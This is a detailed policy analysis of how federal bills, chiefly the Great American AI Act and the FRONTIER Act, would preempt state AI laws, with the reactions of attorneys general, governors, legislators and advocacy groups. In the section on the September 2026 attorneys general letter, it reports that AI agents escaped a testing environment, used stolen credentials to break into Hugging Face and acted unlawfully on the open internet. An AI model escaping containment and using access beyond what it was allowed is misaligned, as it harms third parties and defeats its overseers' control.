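Trahan's office accepts that the clause goes beyond frontier safety. It expects the Act to turn SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 into federal standards. But it also expects the Act to preempt California's training-data law, AB 2013, and part of the state's SB 942, which requires AI services with more than a million monthly users to watermark the images, audio and video they generate. A federal agency would develop voluntary standards to replace the watermark requirement. The office defends preempting AB 2013 by arguing that the law burdens start-ups and open-source developers as well as large companies. That may be a good reason to repeal the law, but it means the draft is neither frontier-only nor one-to-one, even as its sponsors read it.

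The dates would also leave a gap, because the ban on state laws would begin when the Act became law, while large developers would have up to a year to publish their plans and hire an auditor. The duties and the ban would expire three years after enactment unless Congress renewed them. Large developers might therefore have no enforceable duty to have a safety plan for the first year, and a federal duty for only the next two.

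A provision outside the draft's preemption clause also displaces some state law. It gives licensed auditors immunity from state lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they audited. Victims could sue the auditors only under federal law, and only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury. The draft's exemption for common-law remedies does not preserve the state lawsuits, because it applies only to the preemption section.

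### Bullock's argument that the clause reaches further

Bullock first compares the phrase "specifically regulating" with two phrases that Congress has used before. "Relating to" is broader, since it would cover any state law that has a connection with AI or refers to it. "Expressly regulates", from the CAN-SPAM Act, the federal law on unwanted commercial email, is narrower. It preempts a state law only if the law's own words name and regulate the forbidden subject. No existing preemption statute uses "specifically regulating", so no court has decided what it means.

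He then argues that courts would probably look at what a state law does as well as what it says. They have done so under federal statutes on energy efficiency, air pollution, trucking and meat inspection, to stop states from avoiding preemption through clever drafting. His main example is *National Meat Association v. Harris*, a 2012 Supreme Court case. Federal law barred states from adding rules for how slaughterhouses operate. California had banned the sale of certain pig meat as part of a law on the humane treatment of animals, and argued that a ban on sales was not a rule about slaughterhouse operations. The Court disagreed because the ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses". If sales bans were exempt, a state could impose any rule on slaughterhouses by forbidding the sale of meat produced in some other way.

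Under this reasoning, Bullock thinks the clause would likely preempt a state law that nominally regulates the sale or use of a chatbot but that companies can obey only by changing how they train the model. Because "development" includes fine-tuning and safety testing, he expects the clause to remove far more than the three frontier safety laws.

Bullock concedes that the statutes in his examples had broader preemption clauses than the Great American AI Act. The comparison with meat is also imperfect because the Act expressly protects state laws on the "distribution" and "offering" of AI products. A ban on offering a certain kind of chatbot fits those words closely. A court could strike down the ban only by deciding that its effect on training mattered more than the text of the exemption.

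### The case for a narrow reading

The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary*, from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, describes the Act as preempting laws "specifically targeting" model development. The findings at the start of the preemption section use the same phrase, but the clause itself uses a slightly different verb. A law can affect training without targeting it, so the "targeting" wording helps the states.

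Some outside analysts also read the clause narrowly. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that many state laws would be unaffected, including those on companion bots and commercial chatbots. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* said the draft would largely preserve states' authority over deployment and consumer uses.

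The newsletter essay *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* is the fullest reply to Bullock. The missing word is "model". Bullock often writes of laws regulating "AI development", but the clause covers only the development of AI models, which the Act defines as sets of weights. A chatbot service or a hiring tool is a system built around a model. State laws often call the company that builds such a system a "developer", but much of that work would count as deployment under the federal draft.

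The two readings give different results for several existing laws:

| State law | Bullock | *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Falls | Falls |
| California AB 2013 (training data) | Almost certainly falls | Part probably falls |
| California privacy rules on automated decisions | Some almost certainly fall | Some probably fall |
| Colorado SB 189 (automated decisions) | Almost certainly falls | Mostly survives |
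| Texas bans on building AI to produce child sexual abuse material or illegal deepfakes | Almost certainly fall | Survive |
| Idaho's chatbot safety law | Uncertain | Survives |

Colorado's law mainly regulates companies that build or use decision-making tools, most of which do not train models. According to the essay, some model developers might escape the law's duties, but there is no reason for the whole statute to fall. In Texas, the attorney general cannot seek civil penalties over a system that nobody has deployed. The essay cites this as proof that the Texas law does not regulate model development. That goes a little too far, because a state that fines a company after release for how it built a product is still regulating development.

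The essay is most persuasive about Idaho, whose law applies to operators, the companies that make a chatbot available to the public. Operators must disclose that the user is talking to AI, have a protocol for suicidal users and protect minors. They can do all this with account settings, instructions to the model, filters on its answers and referrals to crisis services. Many operators do not train models. The law also protects a model's developer from liability when another company's chatbot breaks the rules.

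Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an AI policy advocacy group, makes the opposite technical claim. Its *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) argues that companies can comply with rules against chatbots encouraging self-harm only by training the model differently. It applies the same reasoning to state laws on algorithmic bias and on copying artists' voices. This is too strong as a general claim, because filters can block many harmful answers without retraining. ARI has a better case where a state regulates what the model itself can produce, since a filter leaves the model unchanged. ARI also points out that only developers hold the training records that might show why a system treated people differently by race or sex. A state law requiring developers to keep or disclose those records would come much closer to regulating development.

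Restoring the word "model" does not solve every problem, because the Act treats anyone who fine-tunes a model as the developer of the new version. A small company that fine-tunes an existing model for a children's chatbot would count as a developer, even if it could never afford to train a model from scratch. The definition also complicates repairs. If a state ordered a company to fix a harmful chatbot already on sale, and the company did so by fine-tuning, that work would count as developing a new, undeployed model.

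The watermarking law is another problem for the narrow reading. A watermark appears on what a product generates after release, yet Trahan's office expects the clause to preempt part of that law, without specifying which part. If a rule about a released product's images counts as regulating model development, a company could argue that a rule about a released chatbot's answers does too.

The narrow reading still fits the text better for laws about how companies run their chatbots, which are most of the chatbot laws in dispute. Whether it also fits better for laws about the model itself is less clear. The Future of Privacy Forum, which takes neither side, similarly thinks a law on how companies offer chatbots would be easier to preserve than one that required changes to training or pre-release testing.

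### One chatbot law under four clauses

A hypothetical state law in the doubtful area might forbid companies to offer minors a chatbot if the underlying model encourages self-harm when tested with its filters switched off. The state attorney general could seek civil penalties. A company whose model failed could not comply by adding a better filter. It would have to retrain the model, replace it or stop serving minors.

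The table shows how four kinds of preemption would affect this law. The smaller company in the last column has trained its own model, which is well below the frontier threshold.

| Clause | Frontier developer running its own chatbot | Smaller company running its own chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| House moratorium of May 2025 | Law removed | Law removed |
| Limit by company | Law removed | Law survives |
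| Limit on development, as in the Great American AI Act | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| One-to-one | Law survives | Law survives |

The moratorium would have stopped enforcement because the law regulates an AI system, is written specifically for AI and relies on civil penalties. The later Blackburn–Cruz version might also have blocked it, because a law that forces companies to retrain their models could well have failed that version's burden test.

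If the clause were limited by company, the law would no longer protect children using the largest developers' chatbots. It would still affect those developers somewhat if smaller companies rented their models. A small company could not retrain a rented model, but the law would still forbid it to offer minors a chatbot built on a model that failed the test. The company would have to find another supplier or persuade the developer to change the model.

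The limit on development would probably lead to a lawsuit. The company would argue, as in *Harris*, that the law is in effect an order to retrain. The state would answer that the law regulates offering chatbots to minors, a kind of regulation the Act expressly protects, and that it is aimed at child safety. The state has the better textual argument. But the company could ask a judge to suspend the law until the courts decided, and the preemption clause would last only three years. The company might avoid complying for much of that time even if it eventually lost.

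The state could reduce the risk by rewriting its law to cover the whole service, including its filters. Companies could then choose how to comply, and the law would look like an ordinary rule on deployment. But it would protect children less when a filter failed.

Under a one-to-one clause, the state rule would stay in force whether or not a court called it regulation of development. The Great American AI Act contains no federal duty to train models not to encourage self-harm in children, so the state rule would have no federal equivalent.

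### What a one-to-one clause would need

Bullock calls one-to-one preemption a "very reasonable compromise" and suggests that, if the sponsors intended it, they amend their draft to make that clear. A month and a half after releasing the draft, the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, which Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026) describes as a stand-alone bill drawn from the draft. The House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

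The new bill limits preemption by subject. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), states could not impose new transparency, outside audit or incident reporting duties on AI developers concerning catastrophic risk from frontier AI. The bill sets federal rules in all three areas. It preserves state laws that protect minors, state laws of general applicability and state rules on the deployment and use of AI. The invented chatbot law would survive because it protects minors and does not concern catastrophic risk. AB 2013 should survive too, because it requires developers to describe their training data, not to disclose catastrophic risk.

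The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also defines catastrophic risk more narrowly, restoring the single-incident requirement and requiring a model to "materially contribute" to the harm.

The bill still does not quite match each state requirement it blocks with a federal one. Its yearly audit applies only to developers that, over three years, have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Federal law would not require an audit of a frontier developer below those thresholds, and apparently a state could not require one either. A court could also read the summary's phrase "new substantive obligations" to mean that existing laws survive, yet the summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of statute the clause targets.

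A stricter one-to-one clause could provide, in plain words:

1. A state may not require a frontier developer to publish a catastrophic-risk plan or model report, undergo an outside audit of its catastrophic-risk safeguards or report a critical safety incident, if this Act requires that same developer to do so.
2. "Catastrophic risk" has the meaning in SB 53, including the requirement of a single incident.
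3. A state duty remains in force until companies must comply with the matching federal duty. It returns if the federal duty expires or a court blocks it.
4. If a state law contains several duties, only the duplicated ones fall.
5. All other state laws survive, including laws that a company can obey only by changing how it trains a model. Courts may not infer any wider preemption from this Act's purposes.
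6. If the meaning of this clause is unclear, courts must choose the reading that preserves more state law.

The words "that same developer" prevent a small company from escaping both state and federal rules. The third provision closes the one-year gap in the Great American AI Act. The fifth responds to *Harris* by stating that an effect on training is not enough for preemption, and to *Geier*, the car-safety case in which the Supreme Court found implied preemption beyond the words of the statute's preemption clause. The sixth is the rule of interpretation that Anthropic has asked for. Congress could also list the three existing frontier safety laws by name, which would remove doubt about them but not about laws that states pass later.

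Some doubt would remain about when a federal duty is equivalent to a state one. New York and Illinois require incident reports within 72 hours, while the Great American AI Act allows 15 days. If any federal duty to report incidents counts as equivalent, those two states lose their shorter deadline. If the federal duty must be at least as strict, they keep it, but companies still face different deadlines. California and New York already use the stricter test when they decide whether a federal report can replace a state one. Congress could avoid the dispute by adopting the shortest state deadline.

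Whistleblower protection raises the same problem, because SB 53 protects more disclosures than the Great American AI Act would. The clause above does not list whistleblower duties, so the state protections would survive. Congress would need to write protections at least as broad before replacing them.

Laws that cover both frontier safety and other risks would also cause disputes. If a state required one yearly audit covering both loss of control and risks to children, a court could strike down the first part and keep the second, but only if the state had written the law so that the parts could stand separately. Federal and state rules could still conflict directly. If a federal rule required a developer to keep a security flaw secret and a state law required it to publish the flaw, the federal rule would have to prevail, whatever the clause said about implied preemption.

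The clause also would not stop challenges to state laws on grounds other than this Act. xAI could still argue that a state law violates the First Amendment, and the FCC could still try to preempt state disclosure rules under other statutes.

A narrower clause gives companies less uniformity. Under a one-to-one clause, California could respond to the loss of SB 53 by requiring a shutdown mechanism or a safety standard that models must meet before release. Bullock considers future laws of this kind more important than the existing ones, because he expects states to pass stronger rules between 2027 and 2029 as the risks become harder to deny. In an earlier essay for LawAI, the institute where he works, he argued that Congress should preempt narrow categories of state law one at a time over several years. Companies would then have to return to Congress for each new category and accept a federal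 rule in exchange.

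## Why do state attorneys general and governors resist preemption, and would a narrow clause satisfy them?

Attorneys general resist preemption because they would lose powers to investigate and sue, and governors because they would lose laws they signed. Most of their joint letters object to broad preemption and describe harms that have little to do with frontier AI, so a clause limited to catastrophic risk may be acceptable to many Republican officials. But in September 2026, 26 attorneys general, nearly all Democrats, wrote to Congress about the development of advanced AI and asked it not to preempt any state laws.

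### The attorneys general's letters

A state's attorney general is its chief lawyer and can sue companies on behalf of the public. Groups of attorneys general have written to federal officials about preemption at least seven times since May 2025. The table includes the District of Columbia's attorney general among the Democrats and lists the territories separately.

| Date | Signers | Party split | Request |
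|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 40 | Both parties | Drop the House moratorium |
| 25 November 2025 | 36 | 22 Democrats, 11 Republicans, 3 territories | Keep a moratorium out of the defence bill |
| 17 December 2025 | 23 | 21 Democrats, 2 Republicans | Stop the FCC from preempting state AI laws |
| 10 February 2026 | 40 | 20 Democrats, 18 Republicans, 2 territories | Pass the Senate's Kids Online Safety Act, not the House version |
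| 26 May 2026 | 44 | 24 Democrats, 19 Republicans, 1 territory | Reject the House's KIDS Act |
| 24 September 2026 | 26 | 24 Democrats, 1 Republican, 1 territory | Regulate AI development without preempting state law |
| 4 November 2026 | 45 | Both parties | Pass the Senate's Kids Online Safety Act |

The May 2025 count comes from the law firm Kelley Drye's *State AGs Push Back (Again) Against Proposed State Law AI Ban*. Another law firm, Cohen Seglias, worked out the party split for November 2025 in *Latest Developments in Efforts by State Attorneys General to Preserve Local Authority*. The other splits follow from the lists of signers.

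In the November 2025 letter, the attorneys general warned about scams, "delusional" AI outputs that endanger mental health, and AI tools that engage children inappropriately, according to JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025). The National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* summarises the state laws they defended, which cover deepfakes, deception of voters and consumers, algorithms that set rents, spam calls, and disclosure that a person is dealing with AI. None is a frontier safety law, although California had enacted one, SB 53, that September.

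The attorneys general of 18 states did not sign, but that is weak evidence of whether they favoured preemption. Phil Weiser of Colorado sent his own letter opposing a broad moratorium. Cohen Seglias noted that Tim Griffin of Arkansas had praised the Senate for removing the earlier moratorium. Six months later, 12 of the 18 offices joined the letter against the KIDS Act, a bill on children's online safety.

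More Republicans signed that letter than the one on AI. The attorneys general objected that the KIDS Act would preempt state laws in several policy areas and allow federal intervention that could restrict state enforcement, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition Opposes KIDS Act*. Washington's attorney general said in a statement published by the Islands' Sounder (2026) that state rules on AI chatbots were among the laws at risk. In February, Tennessee's Republican attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, had also objected to "expansive preemption language" in the House version of the Kids Online Safety Act, according to his office's *Attorney General Skrmetti Urges Congress to Pass Kids Online Safety Act* (2026).

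The same officials do support a federal law that sets a floor. The Senate's Kids Online Safety Act would set minimum standards for social media and gaming platforms and let states enact and enforce stronger ones, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Joins Bipartisan Effort* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026), citing Axios, reports that in June 2026 the White House was offering to support that act and other bills in return for preemption of some state AI laws. Such a trade would be awkward for the attorneys general, who favour the Senate bill partly because it leaves state law alone.

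The letter of September 2026 is the one most relevant to frontier-only preemption. Its signers were responding to an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. Anthropic and Meta then acknowledged that their own agents had also reached the open internet and acted unlawfully. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026) lists what the signers wanted from Congress:

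- federal oversight of safety testing, led by experts in model safety
- a government-led response to incidents, with public findings
- experienced leaders who can make safety decisions without regard to profit
- international cooperation to pace AI development and prevent harmful superintelligence
- no preemption of state laws, and full authority for state officials to enforce the federal rules

Safety advocates would welcome most of this list, but the last item rules out a trade some of them would accept. Oklahoma's attorney general was the only Republican to sign. The other Republicans may have objected to federal regulation or to slowing AI down rather than to the demand on preemption, so their absence does not show that they would accept losing state frontier laws.

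### What an attorney general would lose

Attorneys general can subpoena a company's documents and sue it. They often rely on general consumer-protection law, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. One such case led to a $17 billion settlement between Meta and a group of states, which the Illinois Attorney General announced in autumn 2026. Meta must limit minors' daily time on Facebook and Instagram, restrict their use at night and give parents more control.

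In June 2026, a coalition of attorneys general opened an investigation of OpenAI. Letitia James of New York subpoenaed the company for documents on its advertising, efforts to keep users engaged, handling of consumer and health data, and treatment of minors and older people. She also asked about company policies and "sycophancy", a chatbot's tendency to flatter users or agree with them. Tech Times, which took these details from the Wall Street Journal, stressed that the investigation was not a finding of wrongdoing.

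Most of these topics fit general consumer law. A state could sue a company for misleading people about how it used their health data, or for false advertising to older people, under a statute that isn't specific to AI. Illinois sued TikTok in 2024 over business practices that it said harmed children, and a state could make similar claims about features that keep children talking to a chatbot. AI-specific laws would add claims in some states. California, for example, could ask whether a companion chatbot had the protocol for suicidal users that SB 243 requires. Broad preemption would remove that claim and leave the state to argue that the missing protocol was unfair or deceptive.

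Sycophancy is harder to classify. A state might treat it as ordinary deception if a company advertised honest advice while knowing its chatbot flattered people. But investigators would need to ask how the company trained and tested the model, and a settlement might require retraining. Tech Times pointed out that such questions look like oversight of model design, which supporters of preemption most want to leave to the federal government.

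The effect on the OpenAI investigation would therefore depend on the clause. Kelley Drye's *Bipartisan Coalition of State AGs Oppose Federal Effort* read the House moratorium as sparing neutral laws that treat AI like other technology, although a literal reading of its exceptions could have blocked those too. The Great American AI Act protects generally applicable laws, so most of the investigation would probably survive it, but OpenAI could argue that an order to retrain a model regulates development. The FRONTIER Act should not affect the investigation, because flattery and the misuse of health data fall outside its definition of catastrophic risk.

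A clause limited to catastrophic risk would take an existing enforcement power from only three attorneys general, those of California, New York and Illinois. They could no longer seek penalties under their states' frontier safety laws. Illinois's attorney general would also lose the right to the incident reports that developers must start sending in January 2027, unless federal law required companies or agencies to share them.

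General consumer law would be a poor substitute because it lets a state act when a company breaks a published safety promise, which may deceive customers, but does not require the company to make one. Even so, the attorneys general who signed the September letter said they were already "working to hold frontier AI labs accountable under existing state laws" (ABC News, *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI, warn of risks*, 2026), so they would have a strong reason to insist that any clause explicitly preserve those laws.

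### Governors who broke with the White House

Governors have a different stake because they sign state laws and oversee the agencies that carry them out. In June 2025, 17 Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked congressional leaders to remove the moratorium from Trump's budget bill. Ten other Republican governors did not sign. Some may have sided with the White House, but not signing is weak evidence of that.

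Florida Governor Ron DeSantis rejected the moratorium as unpopular and a violation of states' rights, according to Cohen Seglias. He also had his own chatbot bill to defend. Of these objections to broad preemption, only the states' rights argument would apply equally to a clause limited to frontier safety.

Spencer Cox of Utah is closer to the administration. In February 2026 he backed its aim of American leadership in AI, but not at the expense of state safety laws, and spoke mainly about the harm new technology does to minors, according to Nextgov's *Republican governor asserts states’ right to legislate AI* (2026). Nextgov described him as defending a role for states in both the development and deployment of AI. A clause that removed only state rules on development would therefore meet his main concern, but it would not give states the role in development that he defended.

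Cox later helped draft the governors' most detailed joint position. In October 2026, Wes Moore, Maryland's Democratic governor and the chair of the National Governors Association, announced a bipartisan group on AI. Moore argued that governors could not "just sit on our hands" while Congress and the White House failed to act (Sloan, 2026, *Wes Moore forms bipartisan governors group on AI, citing federal inaction*). Republican Mike Braun of Indiana agreed to work with him.

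The group published its principles on 22 November in the National Governors Association's *Governors Call for AI Action* (2026). Its four leaders are Moore, Braun, Cox and Josh Stein, the Democratic governor of North Carolina. They want the federal government to handle national or global dangers from AI development, while states stay free to protect their residents and regulate the use of AI within their own responsibilities. *‘Humans must stay in control’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the plan also calls for independent safety reviews of advanced models, mandatory reports of serious incidents, and federal and state rules that don't duplicate each other.

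This division of labour is the best evidence that a narrow clause could win over governors from both parties. Catastrophic risk from frontier models is a national risk that arises in development, while chatbots for children and automated hiring are uses of AI. Replacing three overlapping state frontier laws with one federal law would also fit the request to avoid duplication.

But the governors did not endorse preemption. Stanciuc reported that the four urged Congress to be careful about overriding state laws and to develop national standards with the states. Their principles are compatible with a federal floor that states could exceed, provided the rules did not conflict. None of the four governs a state with a frontier safety law, so preempting those laws would override other states' laws rather than their own.

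### Governors with frontier laws to lose

Three Democratic governors, Gavin Newsom of California, Kathy Hochul of New York and JB Pritzker of Illinois, signed the three laws that frontier-only preemption would remove. Broad preemption would remove laws in both Republican and Democratic states, which helps explain why opposition to it has been bipartisan. Republican governors would have less reason to fight a frontier-only clause.

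Newsom and Hochul might accept federal rules in place of some state ones. The laws they signed allow an equally strict federal rule on incident reporting to replace the state's, so they have not treated state control of reporting as a matter of principle. But the states decide whether the federal rule is strict enough, and neither governor has made a comparable concession on safety plans.

In Illinois, Republicans also have some stake in the state's law. SB 315 passed the legislature with nearly unanimous support, ABC News reported. Its sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, dismissed Trump's threats against state AI laws, saying Illinois was "pretty independent". According to Sloan, the governors of California, Illinois and three other states issued executive orders or took other steps to set AI standards in September 2026. Congress would be asking them to stop work that is already under way.

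### What state legislators have objected to

State legislators would lose both the laws they have already passed and the power to write new ones. More than 260 of them, counting both parties together, signed a letter against the moratorium in June 2025, according to Quinlan. More than 270 wrote again that November, when Republican leaders were trying to use the defence bill, JURIST reported. National associations of legislatures, cities, mayors and state technology officials also responded to Trump's executive order in NASCIO's *Joint Statement on the Presidential Executive Order*, where they defended state laws on children, workers, mental health, fraud and privacy but did not list catastrophic risk.

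On 16 June 2026, about 200 state lawmakers from both parties urged Congress to reject the preemption clause in the Great American AI Act. They expected the clause to override laws on models trained with copyrighted work or child abuse material, on discrimination against workers and homebuyers, and on consumer privacy. They also predicted that technology companies would use it in court to challenge laws that Congress had not meant to override.

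These are objections to breadth, and the FRONTIER Act, introduced five weeks later, addresses several of them. The lawmakers also argued more broadly that freezing states' ability to respond to AI harms violates the principle that states should be free to experiment. The signatories included Edly-Allen and the sponsors of New York's RAISE Act, Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, but they did not specifically defend frontier safety laws in the letter. They criticised the bill for offering no federal framework to replace state protections, which is fair for training data and discrimination but overlooks the federal duties on frontier developers.

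### Is the objection to preemption itself or to its breadth?

The attorneys general objected to the moratoriums mainly because they were broad and came without federal rules. Their November 2025 letter ended with an offer to work with Congress on "a substantive effort", which leaves room for a federal law that displaces some state rules. But James, who helped lead the letter, argued that every state should be able to enact and enforce its own AI rules, according to The Star's *Dozens of state attorneys general urge US Congress not to block AI* (2025). The coalition included people on both sides of this question, and they did not need to settle it to oppose a ban on nearly all state AI laws.

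Some of their arguments are weaker for frontier safety. In December 2025, 23 attorneys general told the FCC that it had no authority to preempt state AI laws. California's Rob Bonta added that state officials are often the first to receive consumer complaints and can spot new problems quickly, as National Law Review's *State AG's Oppose FCC's Efforts to Preempt State Laws Regulating AI* (2025) reported. This is a good reason to keep state laws on chatbots and scams, but it matters less for a model that might help someone build a biological weapon, because the public is unlikely to notice the danger and complain before the harm occurs.

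The September 2026 letter gives a different reason for state involvement. An AI agent that uses stolen credentials to break into another company's computers is doing something that resembles an ordinary crime, and states already prosecute computer crime. Obernolte and Trahan had introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrow federal bill, two months before the letter. The signers were writing about the same subject, but they still made no exception for it in their demand against preemption.

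No joint letter from attorneys general or governors appears to endorse or reject the FRONTIER Act by name, or to address the clause in the Great American AI Act. The closest evidence is the September letter, which suggests that a narrow clause alone would not satisfy most Democratic attorneys general. Twenty-one of the 24 states on the letter have no frontier safety law, so most signers had no such law to defend. They may want to keep the option of passing one, or fear that a narrow clause would set a precedent for broader ones.

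Republican attorneys general are harder to predict. Eleven of them opposed a moratorium that would have covered frontier safety, and 19 opposed the KIDS Act, but both times they had children's safety laws to defend. A frontier-only clause that clearly protected those laws would probably end their active opposition. It would not necessarily win their support, since many may not want strict federal regulation of AI either.

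### Would power to enforce a federal standard be enough?

Phil Weiser set out the clearest terms for a compromise. In his separate letter of November 2025, *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress RE*, he said preemption would be appropriate if the federal framework was "robust and protective" and state attorneys general could enforce it. He thought the best framework would preempt state authority in most areas. He took the same position on data privacy in 2019, citing the Dodd-Frank law on financial regulation as a model for state enforcement of federal rules.

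Weiser had unusual reasons for accepting preemption. He thought Colorado's own AI law imposed unnecessary costs and needed revision. But he also signed the September 2026 letter, whose 26 signers demanded both state enforcement and no preemption. He may have changed his mind or accepted wording that a large group could support. Either way, the signers did not offer to give up state laws in exchange for enforcement powers.

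Such an exchange could still benefit most attorneys general. The Great American AI Act would give those in 47 states their first frontier safety rules to enforce. California's attorney general could seek much larger penalties than SB 53 allows, and could enforce audit duties that SB 53 lacks.

The exchange has a serious weakness in that bill, because a federal lawsuit over a violation would block a state from suing over it. A Justice Department that favoured the company could file first and settle cheaply. State officials have reason to worry, since the department supported xAI against Colorado and Minnesota. The restriction also resembles the federal intervention that 44 attorneys general opposed in the KIDS Act. Congress could reduce this risk by letting a state join the federal case and object to a settlement, or by letting both suits continue.

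State enforcement would do less for governors and legislators than for attorneys general. In most states, voters elect the attorney general separately, so a governor might gain no control over these cases. Legislatures still could not add duties that Congress had left out. For example, if federal law required companies to publish safety plans but set no minimum standard for them, state attorneys general could punish a company for breaking its plan but could not make it write a better one.

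## What would child-safety, consumer, civil-rights and labour groups lose or gain?

A preemption clause limited to catastrophic risk would override few of the state laws that harms-focused groups rely on, but it would give those groups no new protection. In June 2026 the White House discussed a different trade, in which it would support federal laws on children's online safety and on AI copies of people, and Congress would preempt some state laws in return. Child-safety groups and artists stood to gain from that trade, but AI safety advocates and civil-rights groups did not, and they could have lost state laws if the preemption had been broad.

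### How the alliance formed in 2025

The House moratorium of May 2025 united groups with different aims because it would have blocked nearly every state AI law that any of them wanted. On 21 May, the day before the House vote, 77 organisations asked congressional leaders to drop it, according to Common Sense Media (2025). Four groups led the effort: Common Sense Media, which rates apps and media for families; Fairplay, which campaigns against marketing to children; the Young People's Alliance, a youth advocacy group; and Encode, one of the safety advocates behind SB 53.

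The letter was mainly about children. Its signers warned that states could no longer regulate sexualised AI companions or social media recommendation algorithms, but they also mentioned protections for whistleblowers, which safety advocates wanted. Adam Billen of Encode argued that technology companies could already stall bills in Congress and now wanted to take away the states' power too. Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance said a ban on state laws would give companies the leverage to stop federal ones. Both arguments apply equally to biological weapons and chatbots, so the signers and safety advocates could easily campaign together.

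The campaign grew in June, when more than 60,000 people urged the Senate to remove the ban, with support from Encode, the Center for Humane Technology and Mothers Against Media Addiction, according to Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate*. In a poll for the campaign, more than four in five voters agreed that AI brings risks and that America "shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". That wording makes the poll a poor guide to opinion on a shorter or narrower clause. The more useful finding is that nearly three-quarters wanted both the states and the federal government to set rules.

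At the end of June, Blackburn and Cruz proposed exceptions that covered children and musicians but not frontier safety. These could have split the alliance, but it stayed together because the groups did not believe they would work. Common Sense Media (2025) also complained that the senators had written the exceptions without its input.

Conservative family groups organised on a larger scale in 2026. In March, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, which had signed one of the 2025 letters, launched the Alliance for a Better Future with the Heritage Foundation, the Institute for Family Studies, American Principles Project and others, according to Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules*. The alliance planned to spend at least $10 million that year. Its chief executive, Janet Kelly, accused technology companies of trying to write the rules in Washington "while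 eliminating state protections".

Kelly was nonetheless willing to work with the administration. According to *Inside the Massive Advocacy Blitz to Set AI Regulations* (Mitchell, 2026), she called the White House framework, which recommended preemption, "an excellent start" because it included protections such as age verification. Nathan Leamer, who runs the pro-AI group Build American AI, thought that offering protections for children was the only way to win this coalition's support for preemption.

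### What the groups said about the Great American AI Act

On 18 June 2026 more than 130 groups, including unions and consumer, civil-rights and child-safety groups, signed a letter asking Congress to reject the Great American AI Act. The progressive group Demand Progress organised the letter. Common Sense Media and the Young People's Alliance, which had helped lead the May 2025 letter, signed this one too. The other two leaders of the 2025 letter, Fairplay and Encode, did not, though Fairplay had already criticised the draft on its own. Other signers included the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, and Economic Security California Action, a sponsor of SB 53.

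Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026) praises some of the draft, including its funding for workforce training and its transparency rules for the largest developers. The signers argued that Congress could pass those parts without preempting any state laws. Congress has that power, but companies that want preemption would have little reason to support such a bill.

The signers also expected the distinction between development and deployment to break down. They argued that a company can stop a model from explaining how to build a bioweapon, or from denying loans because of race, only by training it differently. Their argument has the same weakness as ARI's, because companies can satisfy many rules about how a product behaves by using filters and account settings, without retraining the model.

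Their warning about the cost of litigation is more persuasive. A company could claim that almost any state AI law regulates development. An attorney general with a small budget might then drop the case rather than spend years arguing the point, and the company would escape the law without winning in court.

Each kind of group had its own reasons to object. Child-safety groups want companies to design products that do not harm minors, and they rely on state laws such as SB 243, California's law on companion chatbots. In Fairplay's *Statement* (2026), executive director Josh Golin said the draft bill did nothing about suicide, sexual exploitation or unhealthy attachment to chatbots, and he objected that it encouraged schools to use AI. One of his conditions for the bill to go forward was that it not restrict states' ability to protect children from AI.

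The June signers used California's AB 1064 to show how companies might challenge a children's law. The bill would have blocked chatbots that posed certain risks to children, and critics complained that it would force companies to change how they train and evaluate their models. A company could make the same complaint in court under the Great American AI Act. The Act's exemption for deployment would give the state a good answer, but the state would still have to defend the case.

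Consumer groups face the most certain loss. They want honest disclosure, control over personal data and fair treatment by lenders and sellers. The draft exempts the general consumer statutes they use most, but its sponsors expect it to preempt AB 2013, on training data, and part of SB 942, on watermarks. In the *CFA Statement on the "Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026"* (2026), Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America complained that the draft would let AI companies act "with impunity" while often preventing states from protecting people.

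The signers also named laws on self-driving cars as a possible loss. Arkansas, Iowa, Kansas and Kentucky require these cars to be able to obey traffic laws and to stop safely if their systems fail. This example is weaker because the states make the requirement a condition of operating the car, and the draft protects rules on deployment.

For civil-rights groups, the main issue is bias in hiring, lending, housing and health care. UnidosUS, Equal Rights Advocates and Disability Rights California were among those that signed. These groups had less to defend by June 2026 because Colorado had just repealed its duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly preempt the replacement, SB 189, which still entitles people to an explanation of unfavorable decisions. General anti-discrimination statutes would survive, but they don't usually require a company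 to explain what its software did. The draft contains no federal right to an explanation to replace the one in SB 189.

The unions that signed included the Service Employees International Union, the Communications Workers of America, the American Federation of Teachers and AFSCME, which represents public employees. Rules on automated decisions matter to them because employers use automated systems to choose whom to hire. The Writers Guild of America West and the National Association of Voice Actors are also concerned about AI that imitates performers. The signers cited Tennessee's ELVIS Act, California's AB 1836 and Arkansas's HB 1071, which restrict unauthorised AI replicas.

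### What a frontier-only clause would change

Most of these objections would not apply to a clause limited to catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act, introduced five weeks after the June letter, would leave SB 243, SB 189 and the replica laws in place, and should leave AB 2013 in place too. A clause defined by company rather than by type of risk would be much worse for these groups, because it would exempt the largest chatbot companies.

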